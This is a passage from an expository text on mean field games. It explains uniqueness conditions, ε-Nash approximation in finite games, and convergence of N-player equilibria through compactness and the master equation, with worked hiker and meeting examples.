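At time 0, I is zero because both equilibria start from the same distribution. At time T, the value functions equal the final costs and G is monotone, so I(T) ≥ 0.

To see what happens in between, differentiate I and replace the time derivatives using the HJB and Kolmogorov equations. The noise terms cancel after integration by parts. The terms that involve the controls combine into a square, which leaves

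dI/dt = −∫ (F(x, m₁) − F(x, m₂)) d(m₁ − m₂)(x) − ½ ∫ (m₁ + m₂)(∂ₓu₁ − ∂ₓu₂)² dx.

Neither term on the right can be positive, the first by monotonicity and the second because it is minus a square. The quantity I therefore starts at zero, never rises and does not end below zero, so it is zero throughout. The integral of the square must then vanish, so ∂ₓu₁ = ∂ₓu₂ wherever there are players. The players therefore use the same control in both equilibria, so the Kolmogorov equation gives m₁ = m₂, and the HJB equation then gives u₁ = u₂.

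Delarue also presents a proof that does not use the equations. Let α₁ and α₂ be the best controls in two different equilibria with distributions m₁ and m₂. In the first population α₁ costs less than α₂, and in the second α₂ costs less than α₁. Adding these inequalities cancels the effort costs and shows that the players' other costs are lower in total than they would be if the two groups switched populations. This can't be true of crowd-averse players, because switching would take them away from the places their own population crowds most.

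Both arguments need the best control to be unique for a given forecast, which noise normally ensures by smoothing the value function. Without noise, the condition may not guarantee a unique equilibrium. In an example by Graber and Mészáros, all players start at the peak of a symmetric final cost, so going left is as good as going right. Everyone going left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone going right. The two equilibria have the same costs but different distributions of players.

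The hikers' game shows that the condition isn't necessary either. For the final cost (q/2)(x − M)², the integral is −q(M − M′)², where M and M′ are the means of the two distributions. So the condition holds when hikers avoid the mean and fails when they seek it, but both games have only one equilibrium.

### Displacement monotonicity

Gangbo, Mészáros and colleagues (2021), in *Mean Field Games Master Equations with Non-separable Hamiltonians and Displacement Monotonicity*, developed a condition that covers the hikers who seek the mean. It compares two arrangements of the same players. If X₁ and X₂ are a random player's positions in the two arrangements, and m₁ and m₂ are the corresponding distributions, the condition is

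E[(∂ₓG(X₁, m₁) − ∂ₓG(X₂, m₂))(X₁ − X₂)] ≥ 0.

The slope ∂ₓG measures how strongly the final cost pushes a player to the left. The condition therefore means that this cost tends to push players left more strongly in the arrangement where they are further right. For the hikers, the expectation equals q times the variance of X₁ − X₂, which cannot be negative when q is positive.

Without noise or running costs other than ½α², uniqueness takes only a few lines. A player who starts at X₀ travels in a straight line to a point Y. As Graber and Mészáros note, this point satisfies

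Y + T ∂ₓG(Y, m) = X₀,

which balances the cost of going slightly further against the saving at the end. Suppose that the same player ends at Y₁ in one equilibrium and at Y₂ in another. Subtracting the two equations, multiplying by Y₁ − Y₂ and averaging over all players gives

E[(Y₁ − Y₂)²] + T E[(∂ₓG(Y₁, m₁) − ∂ₓG(Y₂, m₂))(Y₁ − Y₂)] = 0.

Displacement monotonicity makes the second term at least zero, so the first must be zero and every player ends at the same point in both equilibria. The same argument works with noise and with running costs that depend on the population if we compare players who have the same starting point and the same noise. Unlike the proof under Lasry and Lions's condition, it does not require noise.

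In potential games, both conditions require the overall quantity to be convex, but Lasry and Lions's condition requires this when two distributions are mixed, while displacement monotonicity requires it when people move from one distribution to the other. The overall quantity for the hikers' final cost is q/2 times the variance of their positions. Suppose that everyone is at 0 in one distribution and at 2 in the other. Mixing the two puts half of the hikers at 0 and half at 2, which raises the variance from 0 to 1. Moving each hiker halfway puts everyone at 1, and the variance stays at 0. Variance is convex when people move but not when distributions are mixed.

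Neither condition implies the other. Displacement monotonicity requires the cost to be convex in a player's own position, so it excludes a cost that is low near two separate towns and higher between them, which the older condition allows. Displacement monotonicity does hold whenever the cost is the average of φ(x − y) over the others' positions y, for any smooth, convex and even function φ. It therefore suits many games in which players want to be close together.

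Gangbo and colleagues credit Saran Ahuja with an earlier condition essentially equivalent to this one, and *Weak solutions to the master equation of potential mean field games* (2022) traces how others used it. *Mean Field Games systems under displacement monotonicity* (2021) applies displacement monotonicity to the two-equation system. The paper also covers models whose cost does not split into separate terms for effort and crowding, for instance because walking takes more effort in a crowd. Graber and Mészáros added two conditions, which restrict how the population's response changes with the forecast. They showed that none of the four conditions implies any other, and they expect more to be found.

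### What a planner would choose

A unique equilibrium can still be inefficient, as in the example of the two roads. In mean field control, a planner picks one rule for everybody to minimise the average cost, taking into account how the rule changes the distribution. Suppose every firm starts with one unit of a good. Selling at speed α for one unit of time costs ½α², and each unit left unsold then incurs a storage fee equal to the average unsold stock. In equilibrium, each firm sells half a unit and pays 0.375. Each unit a firm keeps also raises the fee for the others, so a planner would have each firm sell two thirds of a unit, which lowers the cost to 0.333. In the hikers' game with positive q, the planner's solution is the same as the equilibrium because, to first order, a small shift in the mean does not change the average squared distance from it.

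A planner can nevertheless end up at an equilibrium. In a potential game, the equilibrium equations are the first-order conditions for minimising the overall quantity, similar to setting a derivative to zero. Meynard proved that a planner who improves the control in small steps, using only local information about this quantity, eventually reaches a solution of the game. This solution need not be the planner's best option, because small improvements can lead to a local minimum that is not the lowest one.

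### Interaction through controls, common noise and finitely many states

In many economic models, a player's cost depends on the other players' controls as well as their states. An oil producer's profit, for example, depends on the price, which depends on every producer's output. The cost is then a function of μ(t), the joint distribution of states and controls at time t. This adds a second fixed-point problem at each time, because players choose their controls in response to μ(t), which itself depends on those controls.

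In *Mean Field Games with monotonous interactions through the law of states*, Kobeissi (2020) proved that an equilibrium exists and is unique under an extended monotonicity condition. This condition has the same form as Lasry and Lions's but uses μ in place of m. It roughly means that players prefer to move in the opposite direction from most others, like a buyer who would rather buy when nobody else is buying. Earlier results without such a condition established uniqueness only for short horizons.

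Cardaliaguet gives an example in which investors have to sell their shares by a deadline. Selling fast is expensive, and so is holding shares for long, but the price also falls in proportion to the average selling speed. The average inventory E(t) satisfies

2κE″ + θE′ − 2φE = 0,

where κ is the cost of speed, φ the cost of holding shares and θ the effect of sales on the price. With κ = φ = 1 and no effect on the price, inventories fall at a rate of about 1 while the deadline is far away. With θ = 3 the rate is about 2, because each investor tries to sell before the others have pushed the price down.

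Common noise hits all players together, so it does not average out, and the future distribution is random even in an infinite population. Players therefore need a forecast of m for each possible history of the common shocks, rather than a single path. The value function becomes random too, and Cardaliaguet and colleagues add a third unknown to the system so that the value function does not depend on shocks that have not yet happened. The master equation can also handle such games. The hikers' game stays simple because a shock that moves everyone equally also moves the mean. Each hiker uses the same control as before, with the current mean in place of the fixed one.

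The state can also be limited to finitely many values, such as two opinions or several stages of a disease. The distribution is then a list of shares m₁, …, mₙ, and players choose the rates at which they jump between states. If a rate λ costs ½λ², a player in state i jumps to state j at the rate uᵢ − uⱼ when this is positive, and otherwise does not jump there. The two partial differential equations become 2n ordinary ones, with n running backward in time for the values uᵢ and n running forward for the shares mᵢ. With two opinions, one share and one difference in value are enough to describe the game.

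## Using the infinite-population solution in a finite game

A mean field equilibrium gives each player a rule that depends only on the time and the player's own state. N real players can all adopt this rule, each acting as if the population will follow the path m. They don't have to observe each other or solve the Nash system. N players never match m exactly, so the rule is not exactly optimal and the players are in an ε-Nash equilibrium, where ε is the most that one of them could gain by deviating alone. Djete and Touzi (2026) recount in *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* that Radner introduced this concept to model approximate rationality in oligopolies, where it may be unrealistic to expect firms to find exact best responses.

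### Why a deviator gains little

Let J be a typical player's expected cost in the infinite game. In the finite game, a player who follows the rule faces a crowd close to m, so their expected cost is about J. A player who deviates also faces a crowd close to m, so their expected cost is about what it would be for the same deviation in the infinite game. That infinite-game cost is at least J, because the rule is optimal there. Deviating can therefore lower a player's expected cost by at most the sum of the two approximation errors.

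The errors are easy to see in *A rank based mean field game in the strong formulation* (2016), where a player's final reward depends on its rank, the share of players at or below its own state. The deviator's rank differs from its rank in the infinite population because the deviator is itself counted, which changes the rank by at most 1/N, and because the other N − 1 players are only a random sample from m. With 100 players, the first effect is at most 0.01, while the largest gap between the sample's distribution function and the true one averages almost 0.09. With 10,000 players, the figures are 0.0001 and 0.009. If the reward changes at most in proportion to the change in rank, the gain from deviating is of order N^(−1/2), almost all of it due to sampling error. If the reward is only continuous and bounded, the gain still vanishes as N grows, but the proof gives no rate.

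Carmona and Delarue cover a large class of games in which the population can also affect how players move, so one player's deviation might change how the others move. They prove that the empirical distribution stays close to m if everyone follows the rule, using the same imaginary twins as in the theorem about particles.

Now suppose player 1 deviates. Its weight in the empirical distribution is 1/N, so the direct effect on the others is small. The others also affect one another, but over a finite time this multiplies the effect only by a bounded factor. The mean squared displacement of each other player is at most a constant times 1/N times the mean squared change in player 1's control. Player 1 could still move the others with a very large effort, but effort costs grow at least as fast as the square of the effort, so this would cost more than it could save. The proof can therefore ignore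 deviations above a fixed level of effort.

By the same estimates, player 1 cannot use a fixed budget of effort to push any player's cost much below J.

### How fast the gain shrinks

For players whose states have d coordinates, Carmona and Delarue bound the gain by

ε = c N^(−1/(d+4)),

where c does not depend on N. With d = 1, a hundred times as many players reduce this bound by a factor of 2.5. With d = 10, the same increase reduces it by only 28%. The dimension matters because a sample covers a high-dimensional space poorly. A thousand evenly spaced points are about 0.001 apart on a line of length 1, but about 0.1 apart in a cube with sides of length 1.

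Carmona and Delarue note that their rate is not optimal. Huang, Malhamé and Caines had already obtained N^(−1/2) in 2006 for games in which players affect each other through averages over the population. The sampling error of an average falls like N^(−1/2) in any dimension, so the slower rates are needed only when costs can depend on the distribution in more complicated ways. These rates are all upper bounds, usually with constants that nobody has computed for a particular application, so they show that the approximation improves with N but not whether 50 players are enough.

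### What the guarantee requires

Carmona and Delarue assume that a player's velocity is linear in its own state and control, apart from a term that depends on the population. Costs must be convex in state and control together, and can change only at a limited rate as the distribution changes. The noise has constant strength, possibly zero. A player who deviates may use any information about the past, including the noise that affected every other player.

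The theorem doesn't require Lasry and Lions's monotonicity condition or a unique equilibrium. If the infinite-population game has three equilibria, each provides an approximate equilibrium for the finite game.

The approximation can fail when players leave the game. Campi and Fischer (2016), in *N-player games and mean field games with absorption*, study games in which players drop out when they reach a boundary, like banks that default, and the crowd includes only those who remain. The limit strategy still gives an approximate equilibrium if noise acts in every direction and the strategy varies continuously with the player's state. They also construct a game without noise in which the limit strategy is not even nearly optimal. In this game, the cost jumps at the boundary, and the small difference between the actual crowd and m changes how well a player can control whether they reach it.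 Noise normally smooths out this sensitivity to small differences. In games without such a boundary, the approximation works even without noise.

Most results also bound the gain only on average over a player's possible starting states, so a few players in unusual positions could still gain a lot. In their one-period model, Djete and Touzi show that even the largest gain approaches zero among players who start within a distance n^δ of the origin, where n is the number of players. The exponent δ must be below 1/p, where p describes how sensitive the game is to outliers. For p = 2 and 10,000 players, the radius can be almost 100. The radius is limited because a player who starts a distance R from everyone else moves the population mean by R/n, which is small only if R is much smaller than n. If the effect of distance is capped so that no single player can matter much, the result covers all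 players. Djete and Touzi prove similar results in continuous time, but without a rate of convergence.

A bound on what a player can gain by deviating at the start of the game may not hold later. *Strategic Index Reconstitution* (2026), which models traders around a change in the composition of a stock index, shows that when n traders all start without a position and use the infinite-population trading rates, each has a possible gain of order 1/n from deviating. The paper doesn't claim this for a game that resumes after a trader has already deviated.

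### A meeting that starts when 90% have arrived

The lecture notes by Guéant, Lasry and Lions contain an example where one can compare the finite and infinite games directly. A meeting starts at the scheduled time or when 90% of the participants have arrived, whichever is later. Each participant chooses an intended arrival time τ, in minutes after the scheduled time, and actually arrives at τ plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of, say, 5 minutes. Participants incur a penalty of, say, 1 for each minute they arrive after the scheduled time, each minute they arrive after the actual start, and each minute they wait for the start.

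In an infinite population the start time T is a fixed number. Aiming a minute later costs 1 if the participant arrives after the scheduled time and another 1 if they arrive after T, but saves 1 if they arrive before T. At the best τ these effects balance:

P(after the scheduled time) + P(after T) = P(before T).

In equilibrium everybody chooses the same τ, and T is the moment when 90% have arrived. The last two probabilities are then 0.1 and 0.9, so each participant is late for the scheduled time with probability 0.8. For the normal distribution, this means τ = 0.84 × 5 = 4.2 minutes, and the meeting starts 1.28 standard deviations after τ, 10.6 minutes late.

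A punctual start would not be an equilibrium. If people expected one, they would aim to be 2.2 minutes early, but because of random delays it would take until 4.3 minutes after the scheduled time for 90% of them to arrive. If they expected that delay, they would come later, and the meeting would start 6.9 minutes late. Repeating this reasoning leads to a start 10.6 minutes late.

With N participants, each one has some influence on T. If N = 10, the meeting starts when the ninth person arrives. Someone among the first eight could still save waiting time by coming a little later, and the tenth would miss more of the meeting. But if the ninth person comes a little later, the meeting also starts a little later, so that person neither waits less nor misses anything. By symmetry, each participant has a 1/N chance of being the one whose arrival starts the meeting. The probability of arriving before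 the start and having to wait is therefore 0.9 − 1/N, and the condition becomes

P(after the scheduled time) = 0.8 − 1/N.

(This ignores the tiny chance that 90% arrive before the scheduled time.) Participants aim to arrive earlier than in the infinite game because coming late is less likely to save them a wait. Guéant, Lasry and Lions prove that the two equilibria differ by order 1/N. In their proof, the conditions for the best τ in the two games differ by order 1/N, and so do their solutions, because the probability of being late changes steadily with τ.

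| Participants | Intended arrival (minutes late) | Average start (minutes late) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.62 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 4.03 | 10.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.19 | 10.6 |
| limit | 4.21 | 10.6 |

Suppose ten participants use the infinite-population rule and all aim for 4.2 minutes late. One of them could do better by aiming roughly 45 seconds earlier, but the gain is equivalent to only about two seconds of waiting. With 100 participants, it falls to about 0.02 seconds. The error in τ is of order 1/N, but the gain from correcting it is of order 1/N² because a small departure from the best choice has almost no effect on the cost. For ten people, the limit is therefore a poor prediction of when the meeting starts, but nobody has much reason to abandon the infinite-population strategy.

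### Hikers who count themselves

The hikers who want to end the day near the group's mean position also have an explicit finite game. Let there be N of them, with effort cost ½α² and final cost (q/2)(Xᵢ − X̄)², where X̄ is now the average of all N final positions, including the hiker's own. A hiker who moves a kilometre shifts the average by 1/N kilometres, and so changes the distance to it by only 1 − 1/N. If the others use open-loop strategies, they do not react. Without noise, hiker i therefore walks at a constant velocity that satisfies

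αᵢ = −q′ (Xᵢ(T) − X̄(T)), with q′ = q(1 − 1/N).

Adding up these equations shows that the velocities sum to zero, so X̄ does not move. Each hiker's final distance from X̄ is then the initial distance plus αᵢT. Substituting this gives

αᵢ = −[q′/(1 + q′T)] (Xᵢ(0) − X̄).

This is the infinite-population formula with q′ in place of q. For q = T = 1, the initial response per kilometre of distance is 0.474 with ten hikers and 0.497 with a hundred, compared with 0.5 in the limit. With noise, the initial response is the same, and hikers then keep adjusting to their current distance from the average.

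The game is a special case of the bank model in which there is no automatic drift and only the final distance counts. Carmona's closed-loop formula for that model gives 0.452 and 0.495. For large N, the closed-loop result is about twice as far from the limit as the open-loop result, because each hiker also relies on the others to follow the average.

One can also calculate how much a hiker gains by abandoning the infinite-population rule. With q = T = 1, no noise, and starting points drawn at random with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 2 kilometres, the rule has everyone walk halfway to 0. By walking slightly less far, a hiker who starts 2 kilometres away and cannot see the others could lower an expected cost of about 0.95 by 0.010 when N = 10. When N = 100 the gain is 0.0001. A hiker who knows where all the others started can also correct for the difference between their actual mean and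 0, which raises the average gain to 0.030 when N = 10 and 0.0026 when N = 100. The gain from allowing for one's own weight in the average is only of order 1/N², while the gain from knowing the sampling error is of order 1/N.

General theorems can give weaker bounds. *Linear Quadratic Extended Mean Field Games and Control Problems* (2023) bounds the gain from deviating in a wider class of linear-quadratic games by a multiple of 1/√(N − 1), and the multiple grows with the size of the deviating player's control.

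Games with exact finite-N solutions can be used to check the approximation, but they are rare. Carmona and colleagues note that even a small change to the bank model, such as adding a nonlinear term in the average reserve, makes it hopeless to compute exact equilibria. For such games, solving the infinite-population limit may be the only practical way to find strategies.

### Approximate equilibria that are far from exact ones

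A finite game may have no exact equilibrium near the infinite-population solution, even if players gain little by deviating from that solution. Suppose that N players each choose a number between 0 and 1, and everyone's reward is the average of the N choices. Raising one's own number always raises the average, so in the only Nash equilibrium everybody chooses 1. In the infinite game no single player can affect the average, so any set of choices is an equilibrium, including everybody choosing 0. With N players, everybody choosing 0 is an approximate equilibrium with ε = 1/N, because a player who switches from 0 to 1 gains 1/N. This gain shrinks to zero as N grows, but everybody still chooses 1 in the exact equilibrium.

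The theorems above therefore don't show that players who reach an equilibrium of the finite game will follow the limit strategy. Fischer (2014), in *On the connection between symmetric N-player games and mean field games*, studies the separate problem of when equilibria of the finite games converge to a solution of the infinite one. *Convergence to the Mean Field Game Limit* (2018) identifies some mean field equilibria that no sequence of n-player equilibria approaches, although they can appear as one possible outcome of a randomised limit.

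Cardaliaguet and colleagues point out that the reverse problem is also subtler, because players in a closed-loop equilibrium observe each other, while the limit rule does not depend on the others' actual states.

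## Do equilibria of finite games converge to the limit?

Lasry and Lions wanted to know what happens to the equilibria of N-player games as N grows. The guarantees of the previous section don't settle this, because an approximate equilibrium can be far from an exact one. An economist who uses a mean field game to predict the behaviour of fifty competing firms needs the firms' equilibrium to be close to the mean field one. For finite-horizon games in which players observe each other, there was no general answer until 2015.

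### Why closed-loop games are difficult

Convergence proofs usually start from bounds that hold for every N. The long-run average games of 2006 had such bounds because each player's equation involved only that player's state. In a closed-loop game, the equation for player i's value vᵢ contains the sum of (∂ⱼvⱼ)(∂ⱼvᵢ) over the other N − 1 players. The slope ∂ⱼvᵢ is the change in player i's expected cost when player j moves a little. One would expect it to be of order 1/N, which would keep the sum bounded. But if everybody imitated player 1, ∂₁vᵢ would not shrink as N grows, and nothing in the equations obviously rules this out. In seminar notes on the problem, Cardaliaguet explains that the only general bounds were on the values vᵢ, which do not limit how steep the slopes can be.

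Cardaliaguet and colleagues could list only a few earlier convergence results, including those for the long-run average games and for linear-quadratic games that Martino Bardi had solved explicitly. Fischer adds a result for games with finitely many states and a short horizon.

With an explicit solution, one can simply read off the limit. Take the hikers again, and let hiker i's final cost be (q/2)(xᵢ − M₋ᵢ)², where M₋ᵢ is the average position of the other hikers. The Nash system then has the solution

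vᵢ = ½κ(t)(xᵢ − M₋ᵢ)² + ρ(t), with κ(t) = q / (1 + q(T − t)(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

As N grows, κ approaches k(t) = q/(1 + q(T − t)), the coefficient from the infinite game. With q = T = 1 and no noise, a hiker who starts 2 kilometres from the others' average has a cost of 1 − 1/N, which is 0.9 with ten hikers, 0.99 with a hundred, and 1 in the limit. The cost is lower in a small group because the others also walk slightly toward this hiker. As hoped, the slopes ∂ⱼvᵢ become small as N grows, since they equal −κ(xᵢ − M₋ᵢ)/(N − 1). A similar estimate is difficult to prove without an explicit formula for vᵢ.

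### Convergence by compactness

Fischer and Daniel Lacker made the first general progress in 2014, for open-loop play. Fischer records each player's entire path of states, controls and noise. He gives each of the N paths a weight of 1/N, which defines a random distribution over paths, and follows this distribution as N grows.

Under mild conditions on the starting states and controls, the distributions stay within a compact set, so some subsequence of them converges. To get this convergence, Fischer uses relaxed controls, which assign probabilities to the possible actions at each moment. A control that alternates between −1 and 1 faster and faster has no limit as an ordinary function of time, but as a relaxed control it converges to one that gives −1 and 1 a probability of ½ each.

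In the limit, the players still obey their equation of motion, with the limiting population in place of the empirical distribution. It remains to show that they behave optimally. Suppose a player in the limit could do better with a different strategy. In the finite game, one player can switch to that strategy while the others keep theirs. In open-loop play the others don't respond, so for large N this player gains almost as much as in the limit. But the players started from an equilibrium, or from an approximate one whose epsilon vanishes as N grows, so no such gain is possible.

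Fischer's result allows general costs and does not need noise, but it assumes that the population's path becomes deterministic in the limit, which he calls "a strong hypothesis". This assumption holds if the players' strategies are independent and identically distributed. Exact equilibria with such strategies do not exist in general, but there are approximate equilibria in which each player uses only its own starting state and noise, at least when the set of actions and the coefficients are bounded.

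### Weak equilibria

Lacker dropped the assumption that the limit is deterministic. He proved that limits of open-loop equilibria are mean field equilibria in a weak sense, in which the population's path may be random even if the game has no common noise. Each player still responds optimally to the information available so far, and the random path matches the distribution of the players' states.

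An example shows where this randomness can come from. Players start at 0 on a line and have two hours to move. Moving at velocity α subtracts ½α² per hour from a player's payoff, and a player who finishes at x receives x·g(M), where M is the population's average final position and g(M) is M cut off at −1 and 1. Players therefore want to move in the same direction as everybody else. A player who knows M moves at the constant velocity g(M), so in equilibrium M = 2g(M), which holds only when M is −2, 0 or 2.

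Now suppose that N players all use player 1's individual noise to choose a common direction. They go right if this noise has been positive over the first half-hour, and left otherwise. Until then both directions are equally likely, so the best speed is zero. After that, everybody moves at speed 1 for an hour and a half, and M ends near 1.5 or −1.5. With many players, nobody can gain much by deviating.

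As N grows, player 1 becomes a negligible part of the population but still determines where the population goes. In the limit, the population waits for half an hour and then turns left or right at random. This is a weak equilibrium, but it is not a random choice among the ordinary equilibria, because none of those ends at 1.5 or −1.5.

For open-loop play, Lacker also proved the converse, that every weak equilibrium is a limit of approximate equilibria of finite games, so the weak equilibria are exactly the possible limits. If Lasry and Lions's monotonicity condition holds and the best control is unique, the only weak equilibrium is the ordinary one, and the finite equilibria converge to it.

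Under closed-loop play, the others can respond when one player changes strategy, so the step that assumes they don't fails. Suppose the others in the example followed player 1 to whichever side of 0 it was on after half an hour. Player 1 could then move right immediately and take the whole population along. Lacker's 2018 paper on closed-loop equilibria gets around this with the averaged bound on players' influence mentioned in the first section. The paper relies on individual noise in every direction, so that a change of strategy can be described as a change in the probabilities of different paths. Every limit is again a weak equilibrium, whether or not the mean field equilibrium is unique.

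These arguments cover a wide range of games but do not show how quickly the equilibria converge, so an economist cannot use them to judge whether fifty firms are enough for the limit to be a good approximation.

### The master equation

Cardaliaguet and colleagues took a different route, using an equation that Lions had introduced in his lectures. Because the players are interchangeable, vᵢ depends only on time, the player's own state and the distribution of the others, m₋ᵢ. If this remains true in the limit, there should be a single function U such that

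vᵢ(t, x₁, …, x_N) ≈ U(t, xᵢ, m₋ᵢ).

The equation for U depends on how U changes when other players move, so deriving it requires differentiating U with respect to a distribution.

There are two such derivatives, corresponding to the two ways of changing a distribution from the discussion of displacement monotonicity. Mixing a small share s of a distribution m′ into m changes a function U(m) at the rate

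∫ (δU/δm)(m, y) d(m′ − m)(y).

This defines the function δU/δm up to a constant, which one fixes by requiring its average over m to be zero. If a random one per cent of the population jumps to y, U changes by about 0.01 times δU/δm at y. The second derivative is the slope of this function in y:

DₘU(m, y) = ∂ᵧ(δU/δm)(m, y).

If each player moves a small distance hφ(y), where y is the player's position, U changes by about h times the population average of DₘU(m, y)φ(y).

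For the population's mean M, δM/δm is y − M, and DₘM is 1 because moving everyone one metre to the right moves the mean by one metre. For the variance, δ/δm is (y − M)² minus the variance, and Dₘ is 2(y − M). Players to the right of the mean raise the variance by moving right, and those further out raise it more. In a population of N players, the ordinary derivative of U with respect to player j's position is DₘU(m, xⱼ)/N. The factor 1/N is each player's weight in the population, and the slopes ∂ⱼvᵢ should scale the same way.

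Now replace vᵢ by U(t, xᵢ, m₋ᵢ) in the Nash system. The time derivative and the terms for player i's own movement keep their form. In the sum over the other players, each ∂ⱼvᵢ becomes DₘU divided by N − 1, so the sum becomes an average over the population. The same happens to the terms for the others' noise. In the limit this gives the master equation, here without common noise:

−∂ₜU − (σ²/2) ∂ₓₓU + H(x, ∂ₓU) − ∫ [α*(t, y, m) DₘU(t, x, m, y) + (σ²/2) ∂ᵧDₘU(t, x, m, y)] dm(y) = F(x, m),

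with U(T, x, m) = G(x, m). Here α*(t, y, m) is the best control of a player at y, which is −∂ₓU(t, y, m) when effort costs ½α². The first three terms are those of the HJB equation. The integral is the rate at which U changes because everybody else moves and the noise scatters them.

The derivation makes only two approximations, each with an error of order 1/N. It drops a small second-derivative term, and it treats players i and j as facing the same crowd, although each player's crowd excludes that player.

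For the hikers, U is ½k(t)(x − M)² + r(t), where M is the mean of m. DₘU is then −k(x − M) for every y, so only the average movement of the others matters. That average is zero because the movements of hikers to the left and right of the mean balance out. The integral is therefore zero, which leaves k′ = k², the same equation as in the standard model.

### From the master equation to convergence

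Suppose the master equation has a smooth solution U. Cardaliaguet and colleagues then compare the unknown values vᵢ with the functions uᵢ = U(t, xᵢ, m₋ᵢ).

They first insert the uᵢ into the Nash system, where each equation turns out to hold up to an error of at most C/N. (In what follows, C stands for constants that don't depend on N.) For the hikers, the two sides differ by exactly

[k²(xᵢ − M₋ᵢ)² − σ²k/2] / (N − 1).

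This is not yet enough, because each of the N equations has an error of size 1/N, and these errors could add up to a total that does not vanish as N grows.

We next track the gap between vᵢ and uᵢ along the true equilibrium path of the finite game. Along this path the troublesome sum disappears from the equation for vᵢ, because it only describes how vᵢ changes as the other players move. The equation for uᵢ keeps a remainder, because the players move at the speeds given by the true values vⱼ, not the approximations uⱼ. In this remainder, the difference between the two speeds for player j is multiplied by ∂ⱼuᵢ, which is at most C/N because U is smooth. The remainder is therefore at most a constant times the average difference in speed.

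By symmetry, all players have the same expected error, so the other players' average expected error is no larger than any one player's. The gap between vᵢ and uᵢ is zero at time T, because both equal the final cost. Going backward in time from T, the gap can grow only at a bounded rate, and it stays below C/N. The proof uses bounds on the slopes of uᵢ but not on those of vᵢ, for which no such bounds were known.

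The resulting theorem says that for any positions x₁, …, x_N,

(1/N) Σᵢ |vᵢ(t, x₁, …, x_N) − U(t, xᵢ, m)| ≤ C/N,

where m is the empirical distribution of all N players. Cardaliaguet and colleagues wrote in 2015 that they did not know whether one could avoid the averaging over players. In the later seminar notes, Cardaliaguet states the same bound for every player separately. The hikers' error of exactly 1/N at a distance of 2 kilometres shows that the rate can be attained, although their unbounded costs put them outside the theorem.

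The players' paths converge too. Give each player a twin with the same starting point and noise who uses the mean field strategy. In the 2015 preprint, the expected value of the largest distance between player and twin over the whole period is at most

C N^(−1/(d+8)),

where d is the number of coordinates of a player's state. This is slow. With d = 1, halving the bound takes 512 times as many players. But strategic behaviour contributes little to it. The true equilibrium paths stay within C/N of the paths that result if players use U with the actual positions of the others. The rest is sampling error, which the proof needs to be small at all times at once.

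Cardaliaguet and colleagues' 2019 book shows why players who observe every rival end up behaving as if they knew only the distribution of positions. Each player responds to the others' positions through a smooth function of their distribution, and in a large population that distribution follows a predictable path.

### What the theorem assumes

The players live on a torus, as in Lasry and Lions's first note, and face individual noise. The Hamiltonian has a bounded slope, so players have a maximum speed. The costs F and G are smooth in the position and the distribution m, and satisfy the monotonicity condition. Common noise is allowed and adds second derivatives with respect to m to the master equation.

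Monotonicity is used to construct the smooth function U, not to compare vᵢ with uᵢ. For each time t₀ and distribution m₀, one solves the mean field system starting from m₀ at time t₀ and sets U(t₀, x, m₀) = u(t₀, x). Monotonicity ensures that the solution is unique, so U is well defined.

U must also change smoothly with m₀. The first step adapts the uniqueness proof to two equilibria that start from slightly different distributions. The integral I(t) is then small at the start, rather than zero, so the difference between the two controls must also be small and the two populations stay close together. To obtain derivatives, Cardaliaguet and colleagues linearise the mean field system around a solution and again use monotonicity to bound the result.

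Any other condition that makes U smooth also works, such as a short horizon or the displacement monotonicity of Gangbo and colleagues. Cardaliaguet expects that without such a condition, U will develop shocks, points where it stops being smooth, after a finite time. The comparison then fails, and only compactness arguments such as Lacker's remain.

The method is also hard to apply when a player's cost depends on the density of the crowd at the player's own position, because a finite group is N separate points and has no density. Cardaliaguet reports a partial solution for games without common noise, in which players measure the density within a small radius that shrinks as N grows. The equilibria converge if the radius shrinks more slowly than N^(−1/(3d(d+1))), where d is the dimension. In one dimension this is N^(−1/6), which for a million players on a circle of length 1 is a tenth of the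 circle's length.

### Rates without the master equation

Solving the master equation is a lot of work if one only wants to know how fast equilibria converge. A newer technique instead tracks each player's marginal cost, which is the rate at which the expected future cost rises as the player's state increases. A forward equation describes the state, and a backward equation, starting from the slope of the final cost, describes the marginal cost, which determines the best control. The finite and infinite games both have equations of this form, so one can compare them player by player, using the same noise in both.

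Mathieu Laurière and Ludovic Tangpi introduced this approach and obtained the first rates for games with interaction through controls, but for long horizons they needed a strong drift that pulls the players' states back. Dylan Possamaï and Tangpi proved rates for closed-loop play under a similar restriction. Joe Jackson and Tangpi replaced this restriction with displacement monotonicity. They also let players control the strength of their noise, but their results cover only games in which players interact through their states.

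Bayraktar and Horikawa (2026), in *Quantitative convergence rates for extended mean field games with volatility control*, combine these features. Their players interact through states and controls, and can influence both the individual and the common noise that affects them. An investor does this by deciding how much money to put into shares, since a larger holding means a larger exposure to shocks that hit the whole market. For open-loop equilibria over any horizon, they prove that

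(1/N) Σᵢ E ∫₀ᵀ |αᵢᴺ − αᵢ|² dt ≤ C/N,

where αᵢᴺ is player i's control in the finite game and αᵢ is that of a mean field twin. The typical difference between the controls is therefore of order N^(−1/2), whatever the dimension of the state. Four times as many players halve it.

The hikers' open-loop game has errors of this size. With q = T = 1, no noise and random starting points with a standard deviation of 2 kilometres, the expected squared difference is 0.10 for ten hikers and 0.010 for a hundred. Almost all of it arises because hikers in the finite game aim for the actual average of the others, while their twins aim for the theoretical mean.

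Bayraktar and Horikawa assume a monotonicity condition related to displacement monotonicity, which also guarantees that the mean field equilibrium exists and is unique. They also assume that the costs and the equations of motion vary smoothly with the distribution. Djete had earlier used compactness to prove convergence for a similar class of games under more general assumptions, but without a rate and without control over the common noise.

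The slopes of vᵢ can now be bounded too. *Distributed Equilibria for N-Player Differential Games with Interaction through Controls* (Lam and Mészáros, 2026) describes recent work that bounds the solutions of the Nash system directly, under monotonicity conditions, and so proves convergence of closed-loop equilibria without first solving the master equation.

### Open-loop, closed-loop and own-state-only equilibria

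Lam and Mészáros study players who see only their own state, like those in Lasry and Lions's first note. The hiker example shows how this kind of equilibrium differs from the other two. The table gives a hiker's initial speed per kilometre of distance from the others' average position, with q = T = 1. For a hiker who cannot see the others, the distance is measured from their expected average position.

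| Number of hikers | Closed-loop | Open-loop | Own state only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.450 | 0.474 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.497 | 0.500 |
| limit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

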